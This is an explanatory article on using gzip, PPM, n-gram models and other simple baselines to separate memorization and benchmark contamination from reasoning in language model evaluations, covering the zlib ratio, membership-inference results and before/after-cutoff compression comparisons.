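# Compressors, n-gram models and other simple baselines for telling memorization from reasoning in AI evaluations

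## What memorization, contamination and a non-neural baseline are

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. A language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually gets a score equal to the share of items it answers correctly. The score doesn't show how the model got its answers. Researchers can investigate this by running much simpler programs, called baselines, on the same items. Examples include the file compressor gzip, tables of word counts, and classifiers whose only input is which words a question contains. These programs cannot reason, so if one of them scores close to the model, the model's score is poor evidence that it reasoned.

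Suppose a multiple-choice question asks how long a journey takes if a train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. The options are 2 hours 15 minutes, 2 hours 25 minutes, 2 hours 35 minutes and 3 hours 25 minutes. A model could subtract one time from the other. It could also reproduce the answer if it saw the question and answer during training. Or it could use only the options. Three of the four have 2 hours, and 25 is the only number of minutes that appears twice, so combining the most common hour and minute values gives the right answer. This shortcut can work because people who write tests often make wrong options by changing part of the right one, which leaves its other parts repeated across the options.

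All three routes earn the same mark on the original question, but changing the question can distinguish them. If the departure time changes to 14:50, a model that only recalled the answer fails, while subtraction still works. Using the pattern in the options also still works if the test writer makes up the new options in the same way, but it fails if the question has no options.

### Recall, reasoning and what lies between them

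Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. In soft contamination, the training data contains an item with the same meaning as a test item but different wording, which makes it harder to detect because a search for the original wording would miss it. For example, the test item might describe a service that leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05, while the training data describes one that leaves at twenty to three in the afternoon and arrives at five past five.

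Memorization is the information a model stores about particular training examples, beyond what general patterns explain. A model that continues "14:40, 14:41, 14:42" with "14:43" may well have been trained on that sequence, but the rule for counting minutes is enough to produce the answer. Contamination is the presence of test material in the training data. Either can occur without the other. A test question may appear once among trillions of words and leave no measurable trace in the model, and models also memorize plenty of text that no benchmark contains, such as software licences.

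Generalization is success on new items that comes from patterns or methods not tied to particular training examples. It is broader than reasoning, since the trick of using the most common hour and minutes also generalizes to every question whose options were created the same way. That trick is a shortcut, which relies on a surface feature that predicts the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Reasoning has no settled definition, but a workable one for tests is deriving an answer from the information in the question, through intermediate steps that would still give the right answer if the details changed.

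A model can use both recall and reasoning on the same problem. Subtracting 14:40 from 17:05, for example, requires remembering that an hour has sixty minutes. A model may also recall a solved problem about a bus and adapt the numbers. Or it may have stored an answer that it could also work out, so finding a test question in the training data does not show that the model needed to have seen it. The practical question for an evaluator is therefore how much of the score would remain if the model had never seen these items and the items had no surface patterns to exploit.

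### Prediction as compression

One can measure a compressor and a language model on the same scale because each in effect assigns probabilities to text. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) divides every compressor into a model, which estimates how likely each next symbol is, and a coder, which gives likelier symbols shorter codes. Coding is a solved problem. Shannon and Weaver proved in 1949 that the best possible code for a symbol with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15.

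The code length of a whole text is the sum of these costs, with each symbol's probability depending on everything before it:

L(x) = −log₂ P(x) = −[log₂ P(x₁) + log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) + log₂ P(x₃ | x₁x₂) + …]

Bits per byte is the code length in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. Lower values mean better prediction. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so 2 bits per byte is a compression rate of 25%, meaning the compressed text is 25% of its original size. The unit is useful for comparing language models that split text into different tokens (words or fragments of words), because the number of bytes is the same for every model.

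A file consists of whole bits, so an encoder can't write a separate 0.15-bit code for one symbol. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the entire message as a single number. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with a three-letter alphabet, A, I and X, and the message AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. These are 0.45 for A, 0.3 for I and 0.25 for X, so the encoder keeps A's part, from 0 to 0.45. For the second letter, the model assigns new probabilities of 0.2 to A, 0.6 to I and 0.2 to X. The encoder divides the remaining interval in the same way and keeps I's part, from 0.09 to 0.36. Encoding the last two letters, X and I, narrows the interval to between 0.322 and 0.341.

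Any number in that last interval identifies the message. To write one down, the encoder repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, recording a 0 when it keeps the lower half and a 1 when it keeps the upper, until the remaining piece lies entirely inside the message's interval. Here that takes seven bits, 0101010, which stand for the piece from 0.328125 to 0.3359375. Ordinary text storage would use 32 bits for four letters. A decoder with the same model can recover the letters by repeating the model's divisions and checking which part contains the number each time.

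The width of the final interval, 0.019, is the probability the model gave the whole message. The message's ideal code length is −log₂ 0.019, or 5.7 bits, so the coder's overhead is a little over one bit. With exact arithmetic, the overhead stays below two bits however long the message is. Of the 5.7 bits, the opening A accounts for 1.2 and the I after it for 0.7. The last two letters together account for 3.8 because the model gave them low probabilities.

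The code length can be calculated from the probabilities without running the coder. Delétang and colleagues point out that training a language model minimizes this same code length. Any compressor can also be used as a predictor. To score a candidate continuation, one compresses the text so far with and without it and takes the difference in length. If the continuation adds d bits, its implied probability is 2 to the power −d. For the train question, one could attach each of the four journey times in turn and pick the one that adds the fewest bits.

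Gzip gives only crude probabilities because its output comes in whole bytes, and a difference of one byte corresponds to a factor of 256 in probability. Delétang and colleagues also used these probabilities to generate text with gzip, one byte at a time, after 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords. Gzip produced unreadable strings of letters, while Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), continued with grammatical sentences about life peers.

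### How gzip, PPM and n-gram models predict text

gzip looks for repeated strings. Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, sets out the format that gzip writes, and the software library zlib writes the same format in a different wrapper. The compressor goes through the text and checks whether the next few bytes have already occurred within the preceding 32 kilobytes. If they have, it replaces them with a pointer that consists of a distance and a length. In "2 hours 15 minutes, 2 hours 25 minutes", the second journey time shrinks to three elements: go back 20 bytes and copy 8 ("2 hours "), then the single character "2", then go back 20 bytes and copy 9 ("5 minutes"). A copy may be 3 to 258 bytes long.

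A second stage gives the pointers and leftover characters Huffman codes, which are short bit strings for common elements and longer ones for rare elements. In one of Deutsch's examples, the four symbols A, B, C and D get the codes 10, 0, 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so the decoder can always detect where one ends. Unlike arithmetic coding, Huffman coding uses at least one bit for every element, even one that was almost certain to come next.

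gzip starts each file with no knowledge of English and has to spell out every word at its first occurrence. Short texts therefore compress badly. On a gigabyte of Wikipedia, Delétang and colleagues measured a compression rate of 32.3% for gzip, and 48.1% when they cut the same text into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Most test questions are shorter than that.

John Cleary and Ian Witten developed prediction by partial matching (PPM) in 1984. It estimates the probability of each character directly, using the longest preceding context that has already occurred in the file. Moffat (1990), in *Implementing the PPM Data Compression Scheme*, gives an example in which the last three letters are "sio". Earlier in the file, "n" has followed "sio" nine times and "t" twice. The program reserves part of the probability for an escape signal, in case the next letter has never followed "sio". In Moffat's improved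 version, the escape's count is the number of distinct letters that have followed the context, here two. The counts total 13, so "n" has probability 9/13 and takes about half a bit to encode, while "t" and the escape each have probability 2/13. After an escape, the program drops the first letter of the context and uses the counts for "io". Further escapes take it to the counts for "o" and then to the plain letter frequencies. An "a", which has followed none of these contexts, needs three escapes and takes 8.13 bits.

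Longer contexts greatly improve compression. According to Moffat, English text takes about 4.7 bits per character with a model of single-letter frequencies, about 3.3 with Ziv-Lempel methods such as gzip, and as little as 2.2 with PPM.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model predicts words much as PPM predicts letters. The main difference is that PPM collects its counts from the file as it goes along, whereas an n-gram model usually takes them beforehand from a large body of text, or corpus. A five-gram model predicts a word from the four words before it. If "journey takes 2 hours" occurs 40 times in the corpus and "25" comes next in 10 of those cases, the model gives "25" a probability of 0.25. Most four-word sequences never occur, even in a very large corpus. When the full context is missing, a model that uses backoff drops the earliest word and tries the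 remaining three, then two, and so on until it finds a match. Many versions reduce the probability at each step.

Some n-gram models blend long and short contexts instead of switching between them. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor that pairs a small language model with such an n-gram model. A context that has occurred n times gets the weight n/(n + 5), and shorter contexts share the rest, so a context seen five times gets half the weight and one seen 45 times gets nine-tenths. When the n-gram model is confident enough, the compressor skips the language model. It does so for 30 to 70% of tokens on highly compressible text, so much of that text can be predicted from counts of the last few words.

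### What counts as non-neural

A non-neural baseline is a predictor that doesn't use a neural network, such as gzip, PPM or an n-gram model. Classifiers that add up a weight for each word in a text also count. One could describe such a classifier as a neural network with a single unit, but researchers treat it as a simple baseline because it has no hidden layers to combine words into more abstract features.

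The strongest text compressors use neural networks, so they don't count as non-neural baselines. Bellard's *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (2019) noted that the best ones used these networks mostly to mix the statistics of many hand-coded models. cmix is the best-known example. Knoll's *CMIX* lists 2,090 separate models in version 20, each of which predicts the next bit of the file. A neural network combines their predictions, with help from a second network, an LSTM, which carries information forward from one step of a sequence to the next. cmix also comes with an English dictionary of 415,377 bytes, so unlike gzip it has information about English before it reads the file.

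Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors by how small they make the first gigabyte of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The total includes the size of the decompression program, because an entrant could otherwise hide the text inside it. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) report in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* that, by September 2026, gzip stood at about 323 MB and the top entry, a descendant of cmix, at about 97 MB. The other rows below come from Mahoney's list as of March 2026.

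| Program | How it predicts | Compressed size | Bits per byte | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | repeated strings, 32 KB back | 323 MB | 2.58 | no |
| xz | repeated strings, up to 1 GB back | 197 MB | 1.58 | no |
| ppmd | PPM | 184 MB | 1.47 | no |
| cmix v21 | many models, mixed | 108 MB | 0.87 | yes |
| nncp v3.2 | network that trains on the file itself | 107 MB | 0.86 | yes |
| fx2-cmix-transformer | cmix descendant | 97 MB | 0.78 | yes |

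The gap between gzip and the leading compressors partly reflects effort, and people are still improving non-neural methods. In *Micro-Diffusion Compression*, Tacconelli (2026) built a PPM-based compressor with no neural network and no training data. It compressed 100 MB of Wikipedia to 1.753 bits per byte, compared with 2.916 for gzip and about 1.17 for cmix.

A weak predictor has an advantage over a strong one for telling recall from reasoning, because its limits are known. If gzip or a table of word counts finds the answer to a word problem about train times, we can infer that it didn't calculate the times. That inference is a little less safe with cmix, a stronger compressor, and it fails with a large language model, which may have solved the problem by reasoning.

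Large language models compress better still, but only if their parameters are not counted as part of the output. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Chinchilla reduced the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, or about 83 MB. Counting the parameters, as Mahoney's rules would require, makes the result 140 times the size of the original file. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so comparing its 83 MB with gzip's 323 MB mixes the effect of better prediction with that of earlier exposure to the same material.

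### Three kinds of baseline

Hurwitz and colleagues use the term "context source" for whatever a compressor has processed before the text in question. The idea applies to every baseline, and the context source determines which explanation of a score the baseline can test.

An item-only baseline uses only the test item. One example is gzip run on the train question by itself, which tests whether the text's own repetitions make it easy to predict without any memory. A language model may give a question a high probability just because the wording is repetitive, which can be mistaken for memorization. The zlib ratio adjusts for this by comparing the model's code length for a text with the text's compressed size.

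A training-data baseline uses the text the model was trained on. The standard example is an n-gram model with counts from that text, and the extreme example is an infini-gram model, which predicts the next token from the longest preceding context found in its corpus. These baselines test recall. If the counts alone lead from the train question to "2 hours 25 minutes", the model could have copied the answer. Such a baseline requires the training data or a public corpus that resembles it. It also depends on wording, so it misses most soft contamination, because a paraphrase shares few long runs of words with the original.

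A same-benchmark baseline has access to other items of the test and their right answers. Typically a researcher trains a word-count classifier on part of the benchmark and tries it on the rest. Success suggests that the benchmark contains shortcuts, which are patterns in how right answers look, or in the wording of questions with a given answer, that recur across items. In a safety test, the shortcut might be a handful of words that appear mostly in harmful requests. Once somebody has thought of the trick with the train times, applying it requires only the four options, but a program has to study other questions first to discover it unaided.

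The same software can serve in all of these roles. Hurwitz and colleagues describe how to make a classifier out of an ordinary compressor. For each class, one joins all the known examples into a text B, measures its compressed size C(B), appends the new item x, and measures again. The item goes to the class with the smallest increase, C(Bx) − C(B). Used this way, gzip is a same-benchmark baseline, although only the last examples in B affect the result because gzip's window is 32 kilobytes. A result for "the gzip baseline" is hard to interpret without knowing what gzip processed beforehand.

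If a baseline answers an item correctly more often than chance would allow, the item didn't require reasoning, though the language model may still have reasoned. If the baseline fails, that rules out only the patterns such a program can detect. Mahoney illustrates this with the digits of π. A model that treats every digit as equally likely needs 3.32 bits per digit, or 415,241 bytes for the first million, yet people have written programs as small as 52 bytes that print π. The digits look random to a program that counts them, even though a known rule determines them completely. A language model that recites the first hundred digits could be calculating or remembering them, and a poor result from gzip doesn't help decide which.

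### Membership inference and AUC

Training data is often secret, so researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in it. This is called membership inference. The simplest detector uses code length, and guesses that a text was in the training data if the model encodes it in unusually few bits.

The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In membership inference, the positive cases are the members. Suppose a detector gives three members the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-members 0.6 and 0.2. The member has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Because the AUC is an average over all pairs, a good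 value does not mean that the detector's verdict on a particular text is reliable.

A detector's AUC also depends on how the members and non-members differ. If the members are old news articles and the non-members are recent ones, the names and dates in them may be enough to tell the two groups apart. To check for this, researchers use a blind baseline, a classifier that guesses membership from the text without access to the model. If the baseline's AUC matches the detector's, the detector's result is not evidence that the model remembers anything.

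## Using compressed size to judge how predictable a test item is

A language model's loss on a text is the code length when the text is compressed using the model's predictions, usually averaged per token. A low loss on a test question may mean that the model memorized the question or only that the wording is easy to predict, so an evaluator needs to estimate how low the loss would be without memorization.

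The estimate of predictability that takes the least compute is the size of the text after compression with zlib. The zlib ratio is the model's loss on the text divided by this compressed size. A low ratio means that the model predicts the text far better than its repeated strings can explain.

### The GPT-2 extraction experiment

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced the ratio in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) to find training text in the output of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They first had GPT-2 generate 200,000 samples and inspected those with the lowest perplexity, which rises and falls with the average loss. They found some memorized text, including the whole MIT software licence, but also many false alarms. Most of these were repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over. Other samples were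 too common to be interesting, such as the numbers from 1 to 100.

The full experiment used three sets of 200,000 samples, each sample 256 tokens long. GPT-2 generated the first set from an empty prompt. For the second, the team made the first 20 tokens more random to vary the openings, and for the third, it prompted GPT-2 with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page. The team ranked each set in six ways and picked 100 candidates from the top 1,000 of each ranking, leaving out near-duplicates. It then searched the web for all 1,800 candidates, and GPT-2's creators checked them against the training data. The table gives the number confirmed as memorized out of each 100.

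| Ranking | Empty prompt | Varied opening | Web opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Compared with zlib size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

zlib came first in all three columns, ahead of two neural networks. But most of what it found was common text, such as news headlines, licences and strings that recur on forums. Only one of its finds was a high-entropy sequence (a random-looking string such as an identification code), while the comparisons with GPT-2 Small and Medium found 13 and 10. The smaller models had trained on the same pages and had presumably learned the common ones too, so what remained was text that only the largest model had stored. zlib removes the repetitive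 samples and leaves the common ones in.

These counts measure how often the top-ranked model outputs were memorized. They don't measure how much memorized text the ranking missed, or how well the ranking would classify test questions that someone else wrote.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Each of the three texts is 1,000 bytes long. The ratio is the model's total code length divided by the zlib size, both in bits.

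| Text | Model's code length | zlib size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, repeated | 80 bits | 240 bits | 0.33 |
| Ordinary article, new to the model | 900 bits | 4,000 bits | 0.225 |
| Ordinary article, memorized | 120 bits | 4,000 bits | 0.03 |

Ranked by code length alone, the repeated sentence looks like the most memorized of the three. Dividing by the zlib size moves it to the bottom, because zlib also compresses it to almost nothing. Zlib compresses the two articles equally well, so the difference between their ratios comes entirely from the model.

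No fixed ratio shows that a text was memorized. A stronger model might encode the new article in 600 bits, which would lower its ratio to 0.15 without any memorization. The threshold has to be set using texts that the same model certainly didn't train on, and those texts should resemble the test items.

### Total loss or average loss

The ratio in the example uses the total code length, but Carlini and colleagues divided the average loss per token by the size of the whole compressed text. The difference didn't affect the ranking in their experiment, because every sample had 256 tokens and the total was always 256 times the average. It does matter when the texts differ in length, because a longer text has a larger compressed size but not a larger average loss.

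Suppose the new article in the example has 250 tokens. Its average loss is 3.6 bits per token, and dividing that by its zlib length of 4,000 bits gives a score of 0.0009. A memorized question of 100 bytes and 25 tokens, which the model encodes in 12 bits and zlib in 400, has an average loss of 0.48 bits per token and a score of 0.0012. The article's lower score makes it look more memorized than the question. Using total code length instead of average loss ranks them correctly, with 0.03 for the question and 0.225 for the article.

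Later studies differ on whether to use the total or average log-probability. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, write the formula with the total. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, use the average, but they chose documents of more than 100 words and cut them to at most 200, which limits the effect of averaging. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, also define the loss as an average. Evaluators should use the total for benchmark questions, because these can range from one line to several pages.

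### zlib as a crude reference model

Koike and colleagues give a theoretical reason for comparing the model with something else. Let P_M(x) be the probability that the language model gives to a text x, and P_Q(x) the probability of x in human writing generally. They prove that, under idealized conditions, the best statistic for membership inference is the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

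"Best" means that no other test finds more members at the same rate of false alarms.

The proof assumes a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If x makes up k of the N training texts, the model gives it the probability k/N. A training set drawn at random from human writing would contain x about N × P_Q(x) times. The evidence that somebody put x there is k divided by that expected number, which equals P_M(x)/P_Q(x). A text expected 0.01 times by chance that occurs once has a ratio of 100, while a stock phrase expected 1,000 times that occurs 1,001 times has a ratio of 1.001, which is hardly any evidence. Real models usually see most of their data only about once and don't reproduce its frequencies exactly, so other statistics may do better, as Koike and colleagues acknowledge.

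Nobody knows P_Q, so every practical method needs a substitute for it. zlib can be read as a reference model whose only information about human writing is the repetition within the text at hand. The correspondence is loose, because the logarithm of Λ is a difference between two code lengths, whereas the zlib ratio divides one by the other. Subtraction would work badly with such a weak compressor, because the difference grows with the length of the text. In the worked example, the model saves 3,880 bits over zlib on the memorized article and 3,100 on the new one, but it would save 6,200 on a new article twice as long. Division cancels most of this effect.

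A second language model is a closer substitute for P_Q because it has also learned English, common facts and standard phrases. Reference-based definitions of memorization also start by comparing the tested model with a second one. A suitable second model is hard to find because, according to Duan and colleagues, it should be trained on the same kind of text but on different documents, and developers who all collect the public web end up with overlapping data. If both models have memorized a test question, both have a low loss on it and the comparison hides the contamination. This can't happen with zlib because it has no training data.

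### Accuracy on models with public training data

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires a model whose training data is known. Most studies use Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile includes web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. Its held-out portion provides non-members, which are texts of the same kinds that the models were not trained on.

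In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested five detectors on Pythia models and released the test as a benchmark called MIMIR. The zlib ratio had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text except GitHub code, where it reached 0.65 to 0.72. A neural reference model did a little better on prose. For the largest Pythia model, its AUC was 0.579 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.524 for zlib, but only 0.559 on GitHub, compared with 0.690 for zlib.

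Detection worked poorly partly because these models went through their huge training set only about once, which leaves little trace of most texts. Duan and colleagues found that detection improved steadily on another group of models as those models made more passes through their data. The other reason is that non-members are rarely entirely new. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in a held-out Wikipedia text also occur in the training data, as do 76.9% of those in a held-out GitHub text.

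Zare Zade and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 on versions of MIMIR that exclude non-members with too much of this overlap. In the version that allows at most 20% of a non-member's 13-grams to occur in the members, the zlib ratio scored 0.503 to 0.565 on Wikipedia, depending on the size of the Pythia model, and 0.798 to 0.857 on GitHub. Results for the 12-billion-parameter model under three different overlap limits suggest an explanation for this gap other than the models having memorized much more code than prose.

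| Largest overlap allowed for non-members | Wikipedia | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of 13-grams | 0.542 | 0.747 |
| 20% of 13-grams | 0.565 | 0.857 |
| 20% of 7-grams | 0.658 | 0.917 |

The model is the same in all three rows, so it can't have memorized more in the last than in the first. Only the choice of non-members changes. Code files share a lot of standard text, so a strict limit removes the typical non-members and leaves only unusual files to represent unseen code, while the members aren't filtered. A detector can then score well by separating typical code from unusual code, which it could do even if the model remembered no individual file. Wikipedia articles overlap less, so the filter changes the Wikipedia non-members less. Some of the GitHub score may still reflect real memorization, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

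They also can't be attributed to zlib. On GitHub with the 20% limit on 13-grams, the largest model's loss alone has an AUC of 0.835. Dividing the loss by compressed size adds only 0.022 there and 0.002 on Wikipedia. On mathematics exercises, under the 7-gram limit, the division lowers the AUC from 0.919 to 0.811.

Zare Zade and colleagues report higher zlib scores for prose on WikiMIA, from 0.643 to 0.720 on the original texts. But WikiMIA separates members from non-members by date, so a blind baseline might also do well on it.

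Koike and colleagues also used MIMIR with 13-gram filtering, and their zlib results are almost identical to those of Zare Zade and colleagues. The two studies' results for neural references differ much more. For the largest Pythia model, one reference had an AUC of 0.585 on Wikipedia and 0.436 (worse than guessing) on GitHub, while the other had 0.668 and 0.693. The zlib ratio is at least easy to reproduce, but its average score over five kinds of prose ranked only tenth of 15 methods in the comparison by Koike and colleagues.

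The ratio of loss to zlib size came fourteenth at a different task, telling machine-written text from human writing. Text written by language models is easier for other models to predict and easier to compress, so the loss and the zlib size fall together and their ratio barely changes. This could be useful for a contamination check. If a language model wrote some of the questions in a benchmark, their low loss might be mistaken for memorization, and dividing by compressed size should correct for at least part of that.

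### Fine-tuned models and small differences between texts

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, leaves stronger traces because the model is often trained on the same data several times. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 13 existing detectors and a new one on fine-tuned models in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. On six sets of synthetic text, including school lessons, stories and how-to guides, the zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.562 to 0.606, compared with 0.553 to 0.592 for the loss alone. A classifier that used only the words in each text stayed near 0.5, so the members and non-members didn't differ in vocabulary and the small signal probably came from memorization.

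The zlib ratio is too weak to settle whether a model saw a particular text. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of texts outside the training data, it identified only about 2% of the texts in the training data.

Replacing zlib with the model as it was before fine-tuning helped far more. On the three sets of lessons, university-style material and stories, the ratio of the two models' losses had an AUC of 0.703 to 0.781. The earlier model has the same grammar and general knowledge and lacks only the fine-tuning data, so it is close to the ideal reference. Chen and colleagues raised the AUC to between 0.808 and 0.854 on the same sets by comparing the two models over many short windows of tokens and counting how often the fine-tuned one did better. zlib is hard to use this way because it produces one size for the whole text, and a few tokens are too short for it to compress.

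Compressed size adds even less when members and non-members are nearly the same text. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, trained Pythia models on sentences that contained personal details, then replaced one detail in each sentence, such as a name or a phone number, with another of the same type. After one pass through the data, the zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.508 to 0.527 at telling the original sentence from the altered one, and the loss alone had almost the same AUC. Swapping one name for another hardly changes the compressed size, so the ratio divides the loss of both versions by almost the same number.

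Satvaty and colleagues did better by comparing the model's probability for the candidate detail with its average probability for five alternatives of the same type, such as other names. Their best version, which also scored the words after the detail, raised the AUC to between 0.545 and 0.636. Benchmark questions allow a similar comparison. For the train question, one could compare the model's loss on the original departure time of 14:40 with its loss on 14:50, 14:35 and other times that would fit equally well.

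### Where compressed size misleads

Compressed size is a poor measure of predictability for short test items because zlib adds about eight bytes to every output for the header, the checksum and the markers for the start and end of the data. The answer "2 hours 25 minutes" is 18 bytes long and has no repeated string that zlib can use, so it compresses to 26 bytes, the same as a random 18-character password. At this length the compressed size is little more than a character count, and dividing by it barely corrects for how predictable the words are.

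The fixed bytes also bias comparisons between short and long items. They make up almost a third of the 26 bytes but less than 2% of a 500-byte result. When the ratio uses total loss, they lower it more for the short item, which then looks more memorized than it is. Subtracting the eight bytes removes that bias, but zlib still has too little text to find repetitions in. One could put ordinary English before the question and count only the bytes the question adds, but the baseline would then no longer be item-only, and its result would depend on the English text chosen.

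zlib's 32-kilobyte window causes errors on long items. Suppose a test item is a long contract in which a clause appears twice, 40 kilobytes apart. A language model that can take in the whole contract may predict the second copy almost perfectly from the first, but zlib can't refer back that far and has to encode the clause again. The model's loss falls while the compressed size doesn't, so the ratio of the two makes the contract look memorized. A compressor with a longer window, such as xz, avoids this error.

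Common knowledge causes errors in items of any length. Carlini and colleagues mention that GPT-2 completed a San Francisco address with 94107, a correct postal code for the city. If a test question contained such an address, the model would have a low loss on the code because many web pages pair it with the city, but zlib would still have to encode all five digits. Rules have the same effect. In "14:40, 14:41, 14:42", zlib has to encode a new digit for every minute, while a model that can count needs almost no bits. A low ratio can therefore come from a memorized question, a well-known fact or a simple rule, and an evaluator would draw a different conclusion about the score in each case.

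The ratio can also miss contamination. Duan and colleagues altered a small fraction of the tokens in texts from the training data and found that existing detectors confidently classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than real non-members. Paraphrasing alters a test question much more, so soft contamination would probably go undetected. The ratio can miss even exact copies, because a model may reproduce a text only after the right opening. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, it continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π and "pi is 3.14159" with 799.

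## Comparing language models with gzip before and after the training cutoff

A low zlib ratio on a single text doesn't show whether the model memorized it. It helps to compare texts from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model can't have memorized an article written after that date. If it compresses earlier articles much better than later ones of the same kind, some of the difference may come from memory.

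The later articles might also be harder to predict for everyone. gzip provides a check on this, because it has no training data and so no cutoff. The evaluator measures the compression rate of both the model and gzip on each period and compares two changes:

model's change = model's rate after the cutoff − model's rate before it

gzip's change = gzip's rate on the later text − gzip's rate on the earlier text

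If the model's compression rate rises after the training cutoff while gzip's stays level, the later text is no less repetitive than the earlier text, so something else must have made it harder for the model to compress.

gzip checks only for repeated strings, as an experiment in Haddadi and Teahan (2026), *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, shows. They took 100 MB of Wikipedia and replaced every letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, which turns "Compression!" into "Pbzcerffvba!". The compression rate of zlib stayed at 36.49%, because the same strings still recurred in the same places. The rate of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, rose from 27.99% to 63.42%. Real text never changes this abruptly, but new subjects or fewer stock phrases could also make it harder for a language model and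 leave gzip's rate almost unchanged.

### Eighty-three months of text

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for 14 open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. The text covers the 83 months from January 2017 to November 2023. The researchers saved a new version of the same 500 Wikipedia articles every month. They also collected BBC front-page articles, scientific papers, and, from 75 GitHub projects, files that were new or had changed by more than half. For every model, they treated 2017 to 2022 as the training period and 2023 as the test period.

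That split is rough because most of the training data for LLaMA, an early Meta model, dates from 2017 to 2020, so two years of text from after its cutoff count as "before". LLaMA's compression rates on Wikipedia and news were already rising in those years, which makes the reported gap smaller than the true one.

The table shows the compression rates of gzip and of LLaMA-65B, the version with 65 billion parameters. The changes are in percentage points.

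| Text | LLaMA-65B, 2017–22 | LLaMA-65B, 2023 | Change | gzip, 2017–22 | gzip, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.573% | 4.673% | +1.10 | 37.78% | 37.66% | −0.115 |
| BBC news | 7.240% | 7.986% | +0.746 | 36.49% | 37.29% | +0.801 |
| GitHub code | 3.303% | 3.756% | +0.453 | 17.94% | 16.21% | −1.73 |
| Scientific papers | 8.394% | 8.376% | −0.018 | 33.07% | 33.00% | −0.073 |

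On Wikipedia, LLaMA-65B's compression rate rose by 1.10 points, or 31% of its earlier value. (Li and colleagues write 20%, but their table gives 31%.) The rate for gzip fell slightly, so the 2023 versions were a little more repetitive, but the model still compressed them worse. The same pattern is stronger for code. On scientific papers, both rates fell by about 0.2% of their earlier values, so there is no sign of a gap.

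### Why the result for news depends on the scale

On BBC news both rates rose, and the conclusion depends on whether the rises are compared in percentage points or in relative terms. In percentage points, LLaMA-65B's rate rose by 0.746 and gzip's by 0.801, a difference of −0.055, so harder text could account for the model's entire rise. In relative terms, the model's rate rose by 10.3% and gzip's by only 2.2%, which leaves about 8% that could be due to the cutoff.

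Whether to compare the rises in points or proportionally depends on how the articles became harder to compress. If the 2023 articles contained more random reference codes, which neither program can predict, each program would need the same number of extra bits, and we should compare points. If the articles were instead less repetitive and contained more new prose per kilobyte, gzip's rate should rise about five times as much as LLaMA-65B's, because gzip needs about five times as many bits for the same prose. A rise of 0.801 points for gzip would then correspond to only 0.159 for LLaMA-65B, leaving 0.587 points of the model's rise unexplained.

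The other models' results fit the second case better. If unpredictable strings had added 0.801 points to gzip's rate, they should have added about as much to every model's rate. But the rates of all 14 models rose by less than that, and nine rose by less than half that amount.

Comparing two language models gives stronger evidence. Llama-2, the successor to LLaMA, has training data up to September 2022. Li and colleagues found similar rates for the two models on BBC articles from October 2017 to January 2020. After that, LLaMA's rate rose, while Llama-2's stayed level until its own cutoff and then rose sharply too. Both models compressed the same articles, so harder articles alone can't explain why their rates separated when they did. The cutoff probably did affect how well the models compressed the news, and subtracting gzip's change in points hides that effect. When a similar model with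 a later cutoff exists, it is a better control than gzip.

### Memorized text or outdated knowledge

A model can do worse after its cutoff without having memorized any articles. If a 2023 article mentions the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a model with training data up to 2020 would give "Boris Johnson" a higher probability and need extra bits to encode the right name. The gap between the two periods therefore combines the effects of wording memorized from old articles and facts that have since changed.

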